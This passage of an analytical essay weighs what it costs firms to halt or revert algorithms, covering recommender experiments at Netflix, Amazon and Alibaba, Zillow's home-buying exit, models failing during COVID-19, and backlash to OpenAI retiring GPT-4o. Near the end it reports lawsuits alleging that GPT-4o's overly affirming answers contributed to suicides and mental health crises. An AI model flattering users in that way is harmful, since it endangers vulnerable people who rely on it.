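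YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said on a trade show panel in January 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) first gave the number as 75% and corrected it the same day, but the version on CBS News kept the error. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018), Mohan was contrasting recommendations with searches. His figure therefore describes how people reached a video, but not whether they would have found that video, or another one, by themselves.

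Netflix has quoted such shares for at least twenty years. When it still rented DVDs by post, about two-thirds of the films rented were ones its site had recommended, according to a New York Times report quoted in *The value of recommendations* (2006). The 80% figure comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked for Netflix. They wrote that the recommender "influences choice" for about 80% of the hours streamed, and that the other 20% comes from search. The recommender includes the "Continue Watching" row, so the 80% seems to include hours from viewers who were already partway through a series and clicked on the next episode.

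### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to estimate how many of the product page visits that come through Amazon's recommendations are caused by them. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their history. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, but someone buying winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

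The researchers therefore looked for products that suddenly attracted many more visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed flat, and found more than 4,000. The extra visitors probably had no prior interest in the recommended products, so their clicks on those products were due to the recommendations.

Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visitors a day, and 12 of them click through to a hat. A television programme then sends 1,000 extra people to the gloves, and 30 of them click on the hat. The recommendation prompts about 3% of visitors to click, so it accounts for only 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9 come from people who already wanted a hat.

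That ratio matches what Sharma and colleagues found. At least 75% of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened anyway, so the recommender generates about 8% of the site's traffic rather than 30%. They think even 8% is too high, because shoppers would search more if they saw no recommendations anywhere. They cite an experiment on a Latin American shopping site that had a similar result, with recommendations raising page views per user by 5–9%.

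The estimate covers only page views, not sales, in 2013 and 2014, and only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list. The products in the sample were more popular than average, and ebooks were overrepresented. Amazon may depend more on its recommendations now, but the old 35% figure isn't evidence of that.

### What online shops lose without personalisation

A retailer can measure lost sales by taking personalisation away from some customers. Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, did this for two years with more than 9 million people. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova) compared customers who saw personalised product rankings with those who saw bestseller rankings. Personalisation raised revenue by 2% and profit by 1.3%. Customers with personalised rankings also looked at fewer products before buying, made 10% fewer returns and were slightly more likely to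 buy again. Reverting to bestseller rankings would therefore cost Wayfair just under 2% of its revenue from customers who see personalised rankings.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* also compares personalised and bestseller rankings in a large experiment at an online retailer. It too finds that personalisation increases purchases, but in this experiment customers searched more, not less.

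The results from Alibaba, the largest online marketplace in China, were very different. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment in which the homepage recommender stopped using personal data for 555,800 customers. The value of sales fell by 81.1% and the rate at which people clicked on products fell by 75.3%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where one of the researchers teaches. The number of different products recommended across these customers fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the space.

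One reason for the difference is how much information the algorithm still has after it loses the personal data. A customer who opens a page of sofas on Wayfair has shown what they want, so a list of popular sofas works fairly well. Opening Alibaba's homepage doesn't show what a customer wants, and the most popular products in China may not include anything they need.

The two percentages also measure different things. Alibaba restricted personal data only on its homepage, and CKGSB does not report whether customers went on to buy the same products through search. If homepage recommendations brought in 10% of a marketplace's sales, an 81% fall in those sales would reduce the total by about 8% at most, and by less if some customers searched instead. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales in the experiment, compared with 79% for leading sellers, so smaller sellers would probably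 complain most if a marketplace gave up personalisation.

Firms are also adding newer kinds of AI that may later be expensive to remove. Columbia Business School describes randomised tests of seven generative-AI tools, including chatbots and improved search, in online retail in 2023 and 2024. The tools raised sales by up to 16.3%.

### A model of what Netflix viewers would do

The most detailed estimate for a whole service comes from *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026). The paper fits a model of how people choose what to watch to 35 days of records from about 2 million US Netflix users, then simulates what those users would do with a simpler recommender.

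In the model, a user each day watches either one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. Each title j has a score for that user:

vⱼ = match with the user's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends the title.

The probability that the user watches title j is

P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(vₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the titles and the 1 stands for watching nothing. Engagement is the probability that the user watches anything at all. The model learns what each title is like from who watches it, without relying on labels such as genre, and it infers each user's current tastes from what they have watched so far. The bonus varies by title and by position on the homepage.

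Suppose there are two titles, a thriller for which exp(v) is 0.2 and a comedy for which it is 0.1. The user watches something on 0.3/1.3 = 23% of days. If Netflix recommends the thriller and this triples its exp(v) to 0.6, the user watches something on 0.7/1.7 = 41% of days, and watches the thriller on 35%. A count of plays from recommendations would attribute all 35 points to the recommender. But the recommendation increased viewing by only 18 points, because the user would have watched the thriller on 15% of days anyway and the comedy on another 2%.

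The effect of a recommendation on viewing is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, who might have watched them anyway. But Netflix also varies its recommendations partly at random to learn what people like. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that if two users look the same to the recommender, chance determines which of them sees a given title. Under that assumption, any difference in what they watch measures the effect of the recommendation.

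The researchers checked the model against a separate randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of one category, such as films, and less of everything else. The researchers measured how much of the viewing lost by the less prominent titles moved to each other title and how much stopped altogether. The model then predicted these shifts using only data from users outside the eight groups. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts. This is good evidence for small changes, since the experiment altered the homepage about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Nobody has checked the model against a change as large as replacing the whole recommender.

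The researchers simulated three replacements. The first was matrix factorisation, an older method that Netflix relied on around 2015. It describes each user and each title by a short list of numbers and recommends titles whose numbers fit the user's. Engagement would fall by 4% with this method, by 12% if everyone saw the same list of the most popular titles, and by 16% if titles were chosen at random.

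So Netflix would keep about 84% of its engagement even with random suggestions, although the recommender supposedly influences 80% of viewing. The model helps explain how both can be true. People who see a recommendation for a title are far more likely to watch it than the average user who doesn't, but 51% of that difference exists because Netflix picked people who were already inclined to watch it. Another 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% comes from picking people who respond to it unusually strongly.

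The 12% figure is the closest estimate of the effect of a reversion. The 4% figure is roughly the loss from rolling back ten years of progress, although the researchers used a basic, untuned version of the old method, so a careful team might lose less. None of the figures applies to a halt, because even the random recommender fills the homepage with titles.

Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because viewers currently trust Netflix's recommendations and would trust worse ones less. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) supports this with an experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. People watched 1.2% of the films in a comparison group. Drawing attention to a film raised the share watched by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points. People evidently treat a recommendation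 as information about quality, which random suggestions would not provide. However, viewers who stopped trusting the homepage might search more, which would reduce the loss.

Netflix's catalogue might also be poorly suited to a popularity list. Targeting most helps moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to some people and not at all to others. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor says that many titles would get little viewing if Netflix did not recommend them to the right people. With a popularity list, Netflix would still be paying for a large catalogue, but most subscribers would see only a small part of it. It could buy fewer titles with broader appeal in future, but that change would take years.

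Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. They would presumably have liked to find that the recommender is valuable, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without Netflix's data. Even so, their estimates are far below the share the company has quoted since 2015.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. All the researchers worked at Netflix at the time. For 60 days in 2025, some subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start while the others received every update. The updates added 0.37% to viewing hours and 0.21% to the number of days on which people watched something. If Netflix found a serious fault in two months of updates, it could withdraw them all and lose well under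 1% of its viewing. As with Twitter's holdout group, the estimate leaves out any habits that people formed around the newer version. The paper also repeats the 80% share, citing Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, and applies it to the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026.

### From engagement to money

A firm can turn such estimates into a yearly loss with a simple formula:

annual loss = R × e × ρ + C.

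R is annual revenue, e is the fall in engagement, and ρ is the percentage by which revenue falls when engagement falls by 1%. C is the revenue lost later from customers who leave because of the change, excluding any losses already counted in ρ.

For a firm with revenue of $10 billion, a 12% fall in engagement and a responsiveness of 0.8, the first part of the formula gives

$10 billion × 0.12 × 0.8 = $960 million a year,

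or about $110,000 an hour. The table applies the same revenue and responsiveness to all three of the simulated replacements.

| Replacement | Fall in engagement | Loss per year | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | $320 million | $37,000 |
| Popularity list | 12% | $960 million | $110,000 |
| Random suggestions | 16% | $1.28 billion | $146,000 |

If the firm had treated an attributed share of 80% as the amount at stake, it would have expected to lose $8 billion a year.

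The 0.8 is an assumption, and ρ is the number firms know least about. A subscriber who watches 12% less this month still pays the full price, so a streaming service may lose almost nothing until people start to cancel. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that many of Netflix's tests increased viewing but had no detectable effect on cancellations. Where a firm sells advertising, less time usually means fewer advertisements, but removing ranking can briefly raise revenue, as it did at Facebook in 2018.

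In Netflix's one public claim about the financial value of its recommender, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled and had to be replaced. That was about 15% of its 2015 revenue. They did not show the calculation or say what they compared the recommender with.

The claim still allows a rough guess at ρ. Zielnicki and colleagues report that, by Netflix's internal estimates, returning to matrix factorisation now would cost about as much as replacing matrix factorisation with a popularity list would have cost in 2015. If that cost is $1 billion, it equals about 2.2% of Netflix's 2025 revenue of roughly $45 billion. A 2.2% loss from a 4% fall in engagement makes ρ about 0.55, which would reduce the $960 million in the example to $660 million. But Gomez-Uribe and Hunt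 wrote "more than" $1 billion, so ρ could be higher.

C can become large if the service stays worse for years. The firm in the example has revenue of $9.04 billion after the reversion. If an extra 2% of customers then leave each year, it loses about another $180 million in the second year, and more after that.

The formula does not suit algorithms that choose advertisements, because those algorithms can affect revenue without changing how long people stay. Meta warned investors in April 2025 that changes to its "less personalised" advertising in Europe could significantly reduce its revenue there within months, but it did not give an amount. Advertising in the region brought in 16% of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, so even if a quarter of that disappeared, Meta would lose 4% of its total. A warning to investors is weaker evidence than an experiment, since companies have legal reasons to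 mention anything that might go badly.

### An hour's halt and a permanent reversion

The $110,000 is what the firm loses in an average hour with a popularity list in place. If it halted the system without a replacement, it could lose all of that hour's revenue, about $1.14 million, which is roughly what it would lose in ten hours with the popularity list. The actual loss would often be lower, because many shoppers would come back later and subscribers would already have paid for the month.

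A firm of this size can easily survive losing $1.14 million in a one-hour halt, so whether to halt the system depends mainly on whether the fault is doing more damage than that. An engineer with clear instructions could decide in a few minutes.

Permanent reversion costs less per hour, but the loss continues indefinitely. If investors discount future income at 10% a year, losing $960 million every year has a present value of $9.6 billion, nearly a full year's revenue. Only the board could reasonably accept that loss. Whether the firm could bear it depends on its profit. If it makes $2 billion a year and cannot cut its costs, it would still make about $1 billion after the reversion. If it makes $500 million, it would start to lose money and would have to shrink or raise its prices.

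A single hourly figure can therefore mislead in both directions. The recommender's value of nearly a billion dollars a year is the wrong number to use when objecting to a short shutdown. But a firm that runs on its fallback for an afternoon with no visible loss has learned little about what a year without the recommender would cost, because cancellations take time.

### Zillow gives up most of its revenue

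Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, using algorithms to estimate what each would fetch. On 18 October 2021 it stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it was closing the business permanently because it could not predict house prices accurately enough.

Zillow closed its home-buying business even though it brought in about $6 billion in 2021, roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue. A large share of revenue therefore does not by itself make a system impossible to switch off. But the business had lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, including a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. Closing it was also expensive. Zillow cut about a quarter of its staff, and it owned nearly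 10,000 homes and had agreed to buy about 8,000 more. Like Knight Capital with its unwanted shares, Zillow had stopped the algorithm but still had to sell what it had bought, and it was still selling homes in 2022.

Zillow's decision is weak evidence about firms whose algorithms make money. Zillow gave up a business that was losing money and kept its website, which earned a profit from estate agents' advertising. By contrast, a streaming service's recommender may add only a small part of its revenue, but almost all of that part is profit, because the service pays for the same films and most of the same servers whether or not people watch. Losing $960 million of subscription income could therefore hurt the service more than losing $6 billion of house sales hurt Zillow.

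## Returning to human judgment during the COVID-19 shock

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic left many firms with models that no longer predicted well. The models had been trained on data from people who commuted, travelled and ate out, and within a few weeks most of those people were staying at home.

Rolling back to an earlier version of a model didn't help, because every earlier version had also been trained on customers' habits from before the pandemic. Many simple fallbacks relied on outdated habits too. In April 2020, for example, the online shop's list of last month's bestsellers might have led with travel kettles and picnic sets. That left human judgment, so the pandemic tested whether people could take over from algorithms.

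### How a demand forecast goes wrong

In the week of 12 April 2020, the ten most common searches on Amazon's US site were all for things like toilet paper, hand sanitiser, disinfectant and face masks, according to Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Phone cases, chargers and Lego, which were usually near the top, had dropped out within days.

Suppose the online shop forecasts its sales of bread machines by multiplying the number of people who view them by the share who usually buy one. In a normal week 2,000 people view them and 5% buy, so the forecast is 100. In the first week of a lockdown 6,000 people view them, and the forecast rises to 300. This change in the input is a kind of dataset shift that engineers call data drift. The forecast would still be right if 5% of viewers bought a machine, but 10% now want one, so the shop needs 600. This change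 in the relationship between views and sales is another kind of dataset shift, called concept drift.

Retraining corrects the error slowly. If the shop estimates the share of buyers from the average of the past four weeks, its estimate is 6.25% after one week of lockdown and reaches 10% only after four. If the share then returns to 5%, the next forecast will be twice what it should be. An employee who followed the news could have raised the order on the first day, but would have had to guess by how much.

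### Halting, correcting or retraining

A firm with a failing model could halt it, keep it running while people corrected its output, or retrain it quickly on new data.

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, retrained the model it uses to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. From mid-March, a measure of how many items its shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, according to Fortune (2020). Instacart made substantial changes to the model and ran it twice as often. It also built a tool that let retailers submit their own limits on how many of an item each customer could buy. By Instacart's count, the tool covered more than 25,000 stores. People decided these limits, which were then applied to customers as fixed rules. Employees could hardly have replaced the model, since nobody at the company could know what was on the shelves of 25,000 stores.

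Stitch Fix, a clothing company, relied more on its human stylists during the pandemic. Its algorithms recommend clothes to thousands of stylists, who decide what to send each customer. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter. The algorithms had not caught up, so the stylists had to anticipate what customers wanted. They already made the final choice before the pandemic, so Stitch Fix did not have to train anyone or reassign any work.

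Some other companies kept their automated systems running and corrected them by hand when necessary, according to the Benton Institute's summary of Heaven's article. An AI consultancy quoted there was more pessimistic, saying that "automation is in tailspin", but it also sold help with such problems. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* lists stock tracking, recommendations and fraud detection among the systems that performed poorly.

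In these accounts, firms often retrained their models or made manual corrections, and rarely halted a system completely. But companies like to tell journalists about problems they have solved, and a firm that switched off a minor model had little reason to announce it.

### What UK banks did

An August 2020 survey by the Bank of England is less open to that bias. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. The results exclude six insurers that also replied, because they were too few to represent their industry. Nine of the banks (about 35%) said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. Even so, banks' use of machine learning and data science was stable or rising. About a third had more applications running than before the pandemic,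 and no bank thought the technology had become less important to its future.

Bholat and colleagues explain that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments, required banks to recalibrate both their traditional statistical models and their machine learning models. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021) concludes that banks need to check their models more continuously instead of relying on occasional tests.

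Banks could have halted models temporarily without the survey detecting it. The survey measured the change in the number of applications, so a bank that halted one model in April and launched two others by August would have reported an increase. It did not measure how much worse the models had become or how much money depended on them.

Banks' forecasts of loan losses also needed human attention. Accounting rules require a bank to set aside money for loans it expects to go bad, based on scenarios for the economy. Bholat and colleagues note that the shock was so extreme that banks had to amend these forecasts. For example, a model that relies on missed payments would not detect the added risk from a borrower who has lost a job but has been granted forbearance, which is permission to pause payments. If the model forecast losses of £200 million, the bank's credit staff might add £50 million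 by hand. The model would keep running, and staff would need to estimate only the losses it had left out.

Lenders did not have to assess whether a borrower was creditworthy before making a Bounce Back Loan, a UK emergency loan for businesses. By October 2020 they had received more than 1.6 million applications. In effect, lenders reverted to a fixed rule under which a business that met the scheme's conditions could borrow. Banks could afford this because the government guaranteed 100% of each loan, so taxpayers would cover the losses.

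### A hospital pauses its sepsis alerts

The clearest example of a halt involves a hospital model that did not bring in revenue. The University of Michigan's hospital used software from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scored patients from 0 to 100 and alerted staff at scores of 6 or more.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts by decision of its clinical AI committee. Nurses had complained that there were too many to handle, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the committee's chair, attributes the problem to dataset shift. COVID-19 causes fever,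 so fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts three weeks after it. Across the 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though there were 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not test whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, though even correct alerts are of little use when nurses have no time to respond.

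Neither Wong and colleagues nor Piatek mentions a replacement. Doctors and nurses were already diagnosing sepsis themselves, so they presumably carried on without the alerts. The model itself seems to have kept running, since *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) uses its scores for adult patients at Michigan up to December 2020.

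Kamran and colleagues used these scores to test how well the model could predict which patients would develop sepsis. They measured the chance that it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. The result was 0.87 when they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, but 0.47 when they counted only the scores from before doctors had started tests or treatment for sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The hospital therefore probably lost very little by pausing the alerts, although the committee could not have known this in April 2020.

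### What it cost to stop

Businesses whose models had failed were in a similar position. The online shop's ranking normally earns £60,000 a week more than the bestseller list would. If a lockdown made the ranking no better than the list, the shop could switch it off without losing money. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence that a firm could give up a model that still makes money.

Amazon switched off parts of a recommendation system that had not obviously failed. In March 2020 it began removing most of the panels that show what other people with similar baskets bought, according to the Bangkok Post's *Amazon Retools With Unusual Goal*. Within about thirty days it also removed the recommendations on its homepage, its deals page and its "frequently bought together" lists, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Trying to Get Shoppers to Buy Less*. Amazon had more orders than it could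 deliver on time and wanted people to buy fewer inessential things. Its efforts to reduce demand lasted for weeks, until delivery speeds began to recover, according to CNBC Africa's *How Amazon tried to get shoppers to buy less*.

One of the world's largest retailers was technically able to remove many of its recommendations within a month, but it gave up much less revenue than it would have in a normal year. If a shop can deliver 10,000 orders a day, and customers place 13,000 with recommendations and 12,000 without, it delivers 10,000 either way. While orders exceed delivery capacity, recommendations add almost no revenue, and they may reduce it if late deliveries drive customers away.

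### Whether people did better

Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, compared managers with algorithms at a European online grocer during 2020. The grocer's system recommended how much of each product to order:

order = forecast sales until delivery + safety stock − stock already held or on its way.

Safety stock is a reserve in case sales exceed the forecast. The system appears to have set it in proportion to the typical size of forecast errors over the past 30 days, but purchasing managers could change it. They rarely changed it before the pandemic but often raised it in 2020. The researchers simulated what would have happened to 28 products if the managers had not changed it.

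The managers' orders kept products available on roughly 84% of days. Following the algorithm would have raised this by 10.6%, to about 93% of days. Average stock levels would have been no higher, so the managers' extra stock was probably in the wrong products or arrived at the wrong time. In pre-pandemic data, the algorithms had no clear advantage in availability.

Wang and colleagues also tried algorithms that adapt faster. The simpler one estimates the variance of the forecast errors, σ², from its own previous estimate and the latest error, ε:

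σ²ₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)σ²ₜ + βεₜ².

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest error gets. Suppose the forecast for flour is typically off by about 20 bags, and one day it is off by 100. With β at 0.5, the estimated typical error rises to about 72 bags (the square root of 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 10,000), compared with about 27 under the 30-day method. In the simulation, the faster method raised availability by 16.2% compared with the managers' orders, to about 98% of days.

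These results probably overstate how well the algorithms would have performed. The researchers measured demand by recorded sales, which leave out customers who wanted flour when there was none left. The simulated algorithms therefore had to meet less than the actual demand on days when the managers had run out. The simulation also covers only one distribution centre and assumes that suppliers would have delivered the same fraction of the algorithms' orders as they did of the managers' orders.

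George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at an American car parts retailer, where an algorithm chose which slow-selling parts to remove from the shelves. The company's buyers overruled it more than half the time. For 12 months, the researchers let the buyers' decisions stand in some stores and ignored them in others. Across more than 30,000 products, overriding the algorithm reduced profit by 5.77%, but for products new to the market, it raised profit by more than 23%.

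The buyers did well with new parts because their suppliers, who also sold to car dealerships, could tell them which ones were starting to sell. The algorithm did not have this information. During the pandemic, past sales also became a poor guide to almost every product, but the grocer's managers had no similar source to tell them how long a lockdown would last. Wang and colleagues suggest that the managers were also short of time, because co-workers were absent and emergencies kept coming up.

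Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested human overrides on a much larger scale. Its algorithms set discounts, which managers can replace with larger ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments at the company, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. The first, on 32,000 products, blocked only the overrides that another algorithm predicted would do badly, and profit rose. The second, on 650,000 products, blocked all overrides. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly. The overrides that the algorithm predicted would do well had increased profit. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but they had no obvious reason to prefer either result.

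Zalando's managers changed only about 7% of prices, and they picked products where they thought they could improve on the algorithm. If the company went back fully to human judgment, they would also have to price the products they had left to the algorithm. Their record on the 7% therefore probably overstates how well they would do if they priced every product.

During the first 21 days of India's 2020 lockdown, payments to businesses through the country's main instant-payment network fell by about 26% in value. The fall was 9 percentage points smaller in industries that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Exposure means how well an industry's work suits machine learning, based on a survey of workers, so it doesn't show which firms used AI or whether anyone overrode it. The figures suggest that more exposed industries coped better, but they don't show whether people would have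 made better decisions than the algorithms.

### Whether people could still take over

Even skilled staff would struggle to take over all of the algorithm's pricing because there are so many products. An average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products, and the algorithm reprices them every week. A manager who spent 30 seconds on each would need 325 hours, or about eight working weeks, to complete one weekly repricing. Managers already save time by setting the same discount in every country, although customers in different countries respond differently.

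People who take over from an algorithm at this scale have to use simple rules, such as 20% off all boots. They can also leave the algorithm on and restrict what it does. In March 2020, an online shop could have capped the price of hand sanitiser at £3 and let its algorithm choose any price up to that. An employee can set such a cap in a minute, and it prevents the pricing error that would most damage the shop's reputation.

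Using an algorithm can also weaken the skills a firm would need if it switched the algorithm off. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms and became worse at detecting cancer. They were still using the software at the time, so the example does not show how they would have performed after losing it. A firm might notice the lost skill only when it switched the software off.

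Some firms may never have known in detail how their models work. Bholat and colleagues found that smaller banks made more use of outside suppliers' models and data because of the pandemic, and they warn that this detailed knowledge stays with the supplier. Some banks also reported that the pandemic had made it harder to hire and keep skilled staff.

It is unclear whether firms are generally less able to fall back on people now than in 2020. The risk is probably greatest where an algorithm makes nearly all the decisions and the people who used to make them have left. It is smaller at a company like Stitch Fix, whose stylists stayed in practice by making the final decision on every order.

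The online shop could keep some of this skill by having an employee price a random 400 of its 40,000 products each week. At two minutes each, this would take about 13 hours. The shop could also compare those products with the rest to see how much profit it loses when a person sets the price. But in an emergency that employee could not price the other 39,600 one by one, so the shop would still need a simple rule for them.

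## User attachment and backlash as limits on withdrawal

A firm with a working fallback and staff who can run it still has to offer the fallback's results to users who expected something else. The remaining premise of the argument from dependence is that these expectations help make switching off impractical. They hardly matter at the online shop, because most customers don't know the ranking exists, but they matter much more for a chatbot that people talk to every day and may even choose by name.

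### Habit, reliance and attachment

Someone who plans dinners with a chatbot may be used to getting a cheerful list. If a new model answers in long paragraphs, they will be annoyed for a week or two, but this is only a habit, and any decent replacement will do. A translator who has spent months refining prompts for one model relies on it for work. They would happily move to something better, but they need time to test it and could lose money if the old model were withdrawn mid-contract. Someone who talks to the same model every night and has given it a name is attached to it, and a more capable model may not comfort them because it is a different one.

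Habit is probably much more common than attachment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that hundreds of millions of people had got used to how ChatGPT responded without feeling that they had a relationship with it. He put the share of users with an unhealthy relationship at "way under 1 percent", according to Barchart's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is very worried*. Altman had a reason to give a low number, but he also had better data than anyone outside the company.

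Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied public complaints about OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, using 1,482 posts on X from the following week. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described reliance on it, for example for creative work, with 6% counted in both groups. People who were merely used to GPT-4o had less reason to post, so the sample may overstate how common attachment and reliance were among users.

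### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users without warning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* presented the change as a simplification because one system would now choose the right model for each request. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, that system broke during the first week and sent some requests to the wrong model, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

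Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users whose workflows had broken from those who felt they had lost a companion. Roth (2025) reported in *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it* that OpenAI relented after one day. Only paying users got GPT-4o back, and at first they had to find it through a setting. The following week OpenAI returned it to their normal menu, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

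*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) connects GPT-4o's return with customers leaving. But Altman told reporters that revenue from OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of GPT-5's launch (Platformer, *My dinner with Altman*). API customers are mostly not the people who were protesting, so this doesn't show how many subscribers left, but Barchart reports that ChatGPT also reached new daily highs in users. OpenAI could probably have kept GPT-4o switched off, but bringing it back was much easier because the company still had the model and could offer it alongside GPT-5.

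The second withdrawal began on 29 January 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had the warmth and creativity people had missed. Two weeks was short notice after Altman's promise, and Platformer had called for at least several months' warning. Business and education customers had until 3 April to replace GPT-4o in their custom chatbots, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

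Users protested again, more loudly than before, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Wu found that daily posts under the campaign's hashtag peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than the previous August's peak. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 28 February. A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October.

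Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to rebuild the model through the API. But four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one people had been using there. The newest version left dated from November 2024. OpenAI will shut down the last two text versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027.

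### Why the second withdrawal held

Between August and January, ChatGPT defaulted to GPT-5 or its successors, and paying users had to select GPT-4o manually. People who had used GPT-4o only out of habit could move to the newer models without making a choice. By the time OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o, most of its remaining users were probably attached to it or relied on it for work. That would explain how the protest could grow while the number of users fell so far.

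OpenAI's 0.1% figure is hard to convert into a number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, based on 100 million daily users, while TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* estimates 800,000, based on weekly users. Daily users are the better base because OpenAI counted people who chose the model each day, but someone who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would be missing from most days' counts.

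Campaigners also objected that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The 0.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, though it is a reasonable estimate of how many the retirement would directly affect.

By then OpenAI also had a better substitute in GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust its warmth. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, but people content with GPT-5.2 had little reason to join the campaign.

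Advance notice probably explains less. The translator had two weeks to test a replacement, but campaigners also had a date to organise around, and the number of posts rose quickly after the announcement.

OpenAI may also have become more eager to retire GPT-4o. By February it faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the lawsuits prompted the retirement. OpenAI's announcement does not mention them, but the company had already described lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If the lawsuits influenced the decision, users' attachment was partly a reason to withdraw the model.

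All of these conditions changed between the two attempts, so one company's experience can't show which mattered most. Customers' gradual move to newer models is the most likely explanation, because it left few customers to lose. But that move depended on GPT-5 and its successors being good enough for most people.

### Replika, Instagram and Facebook

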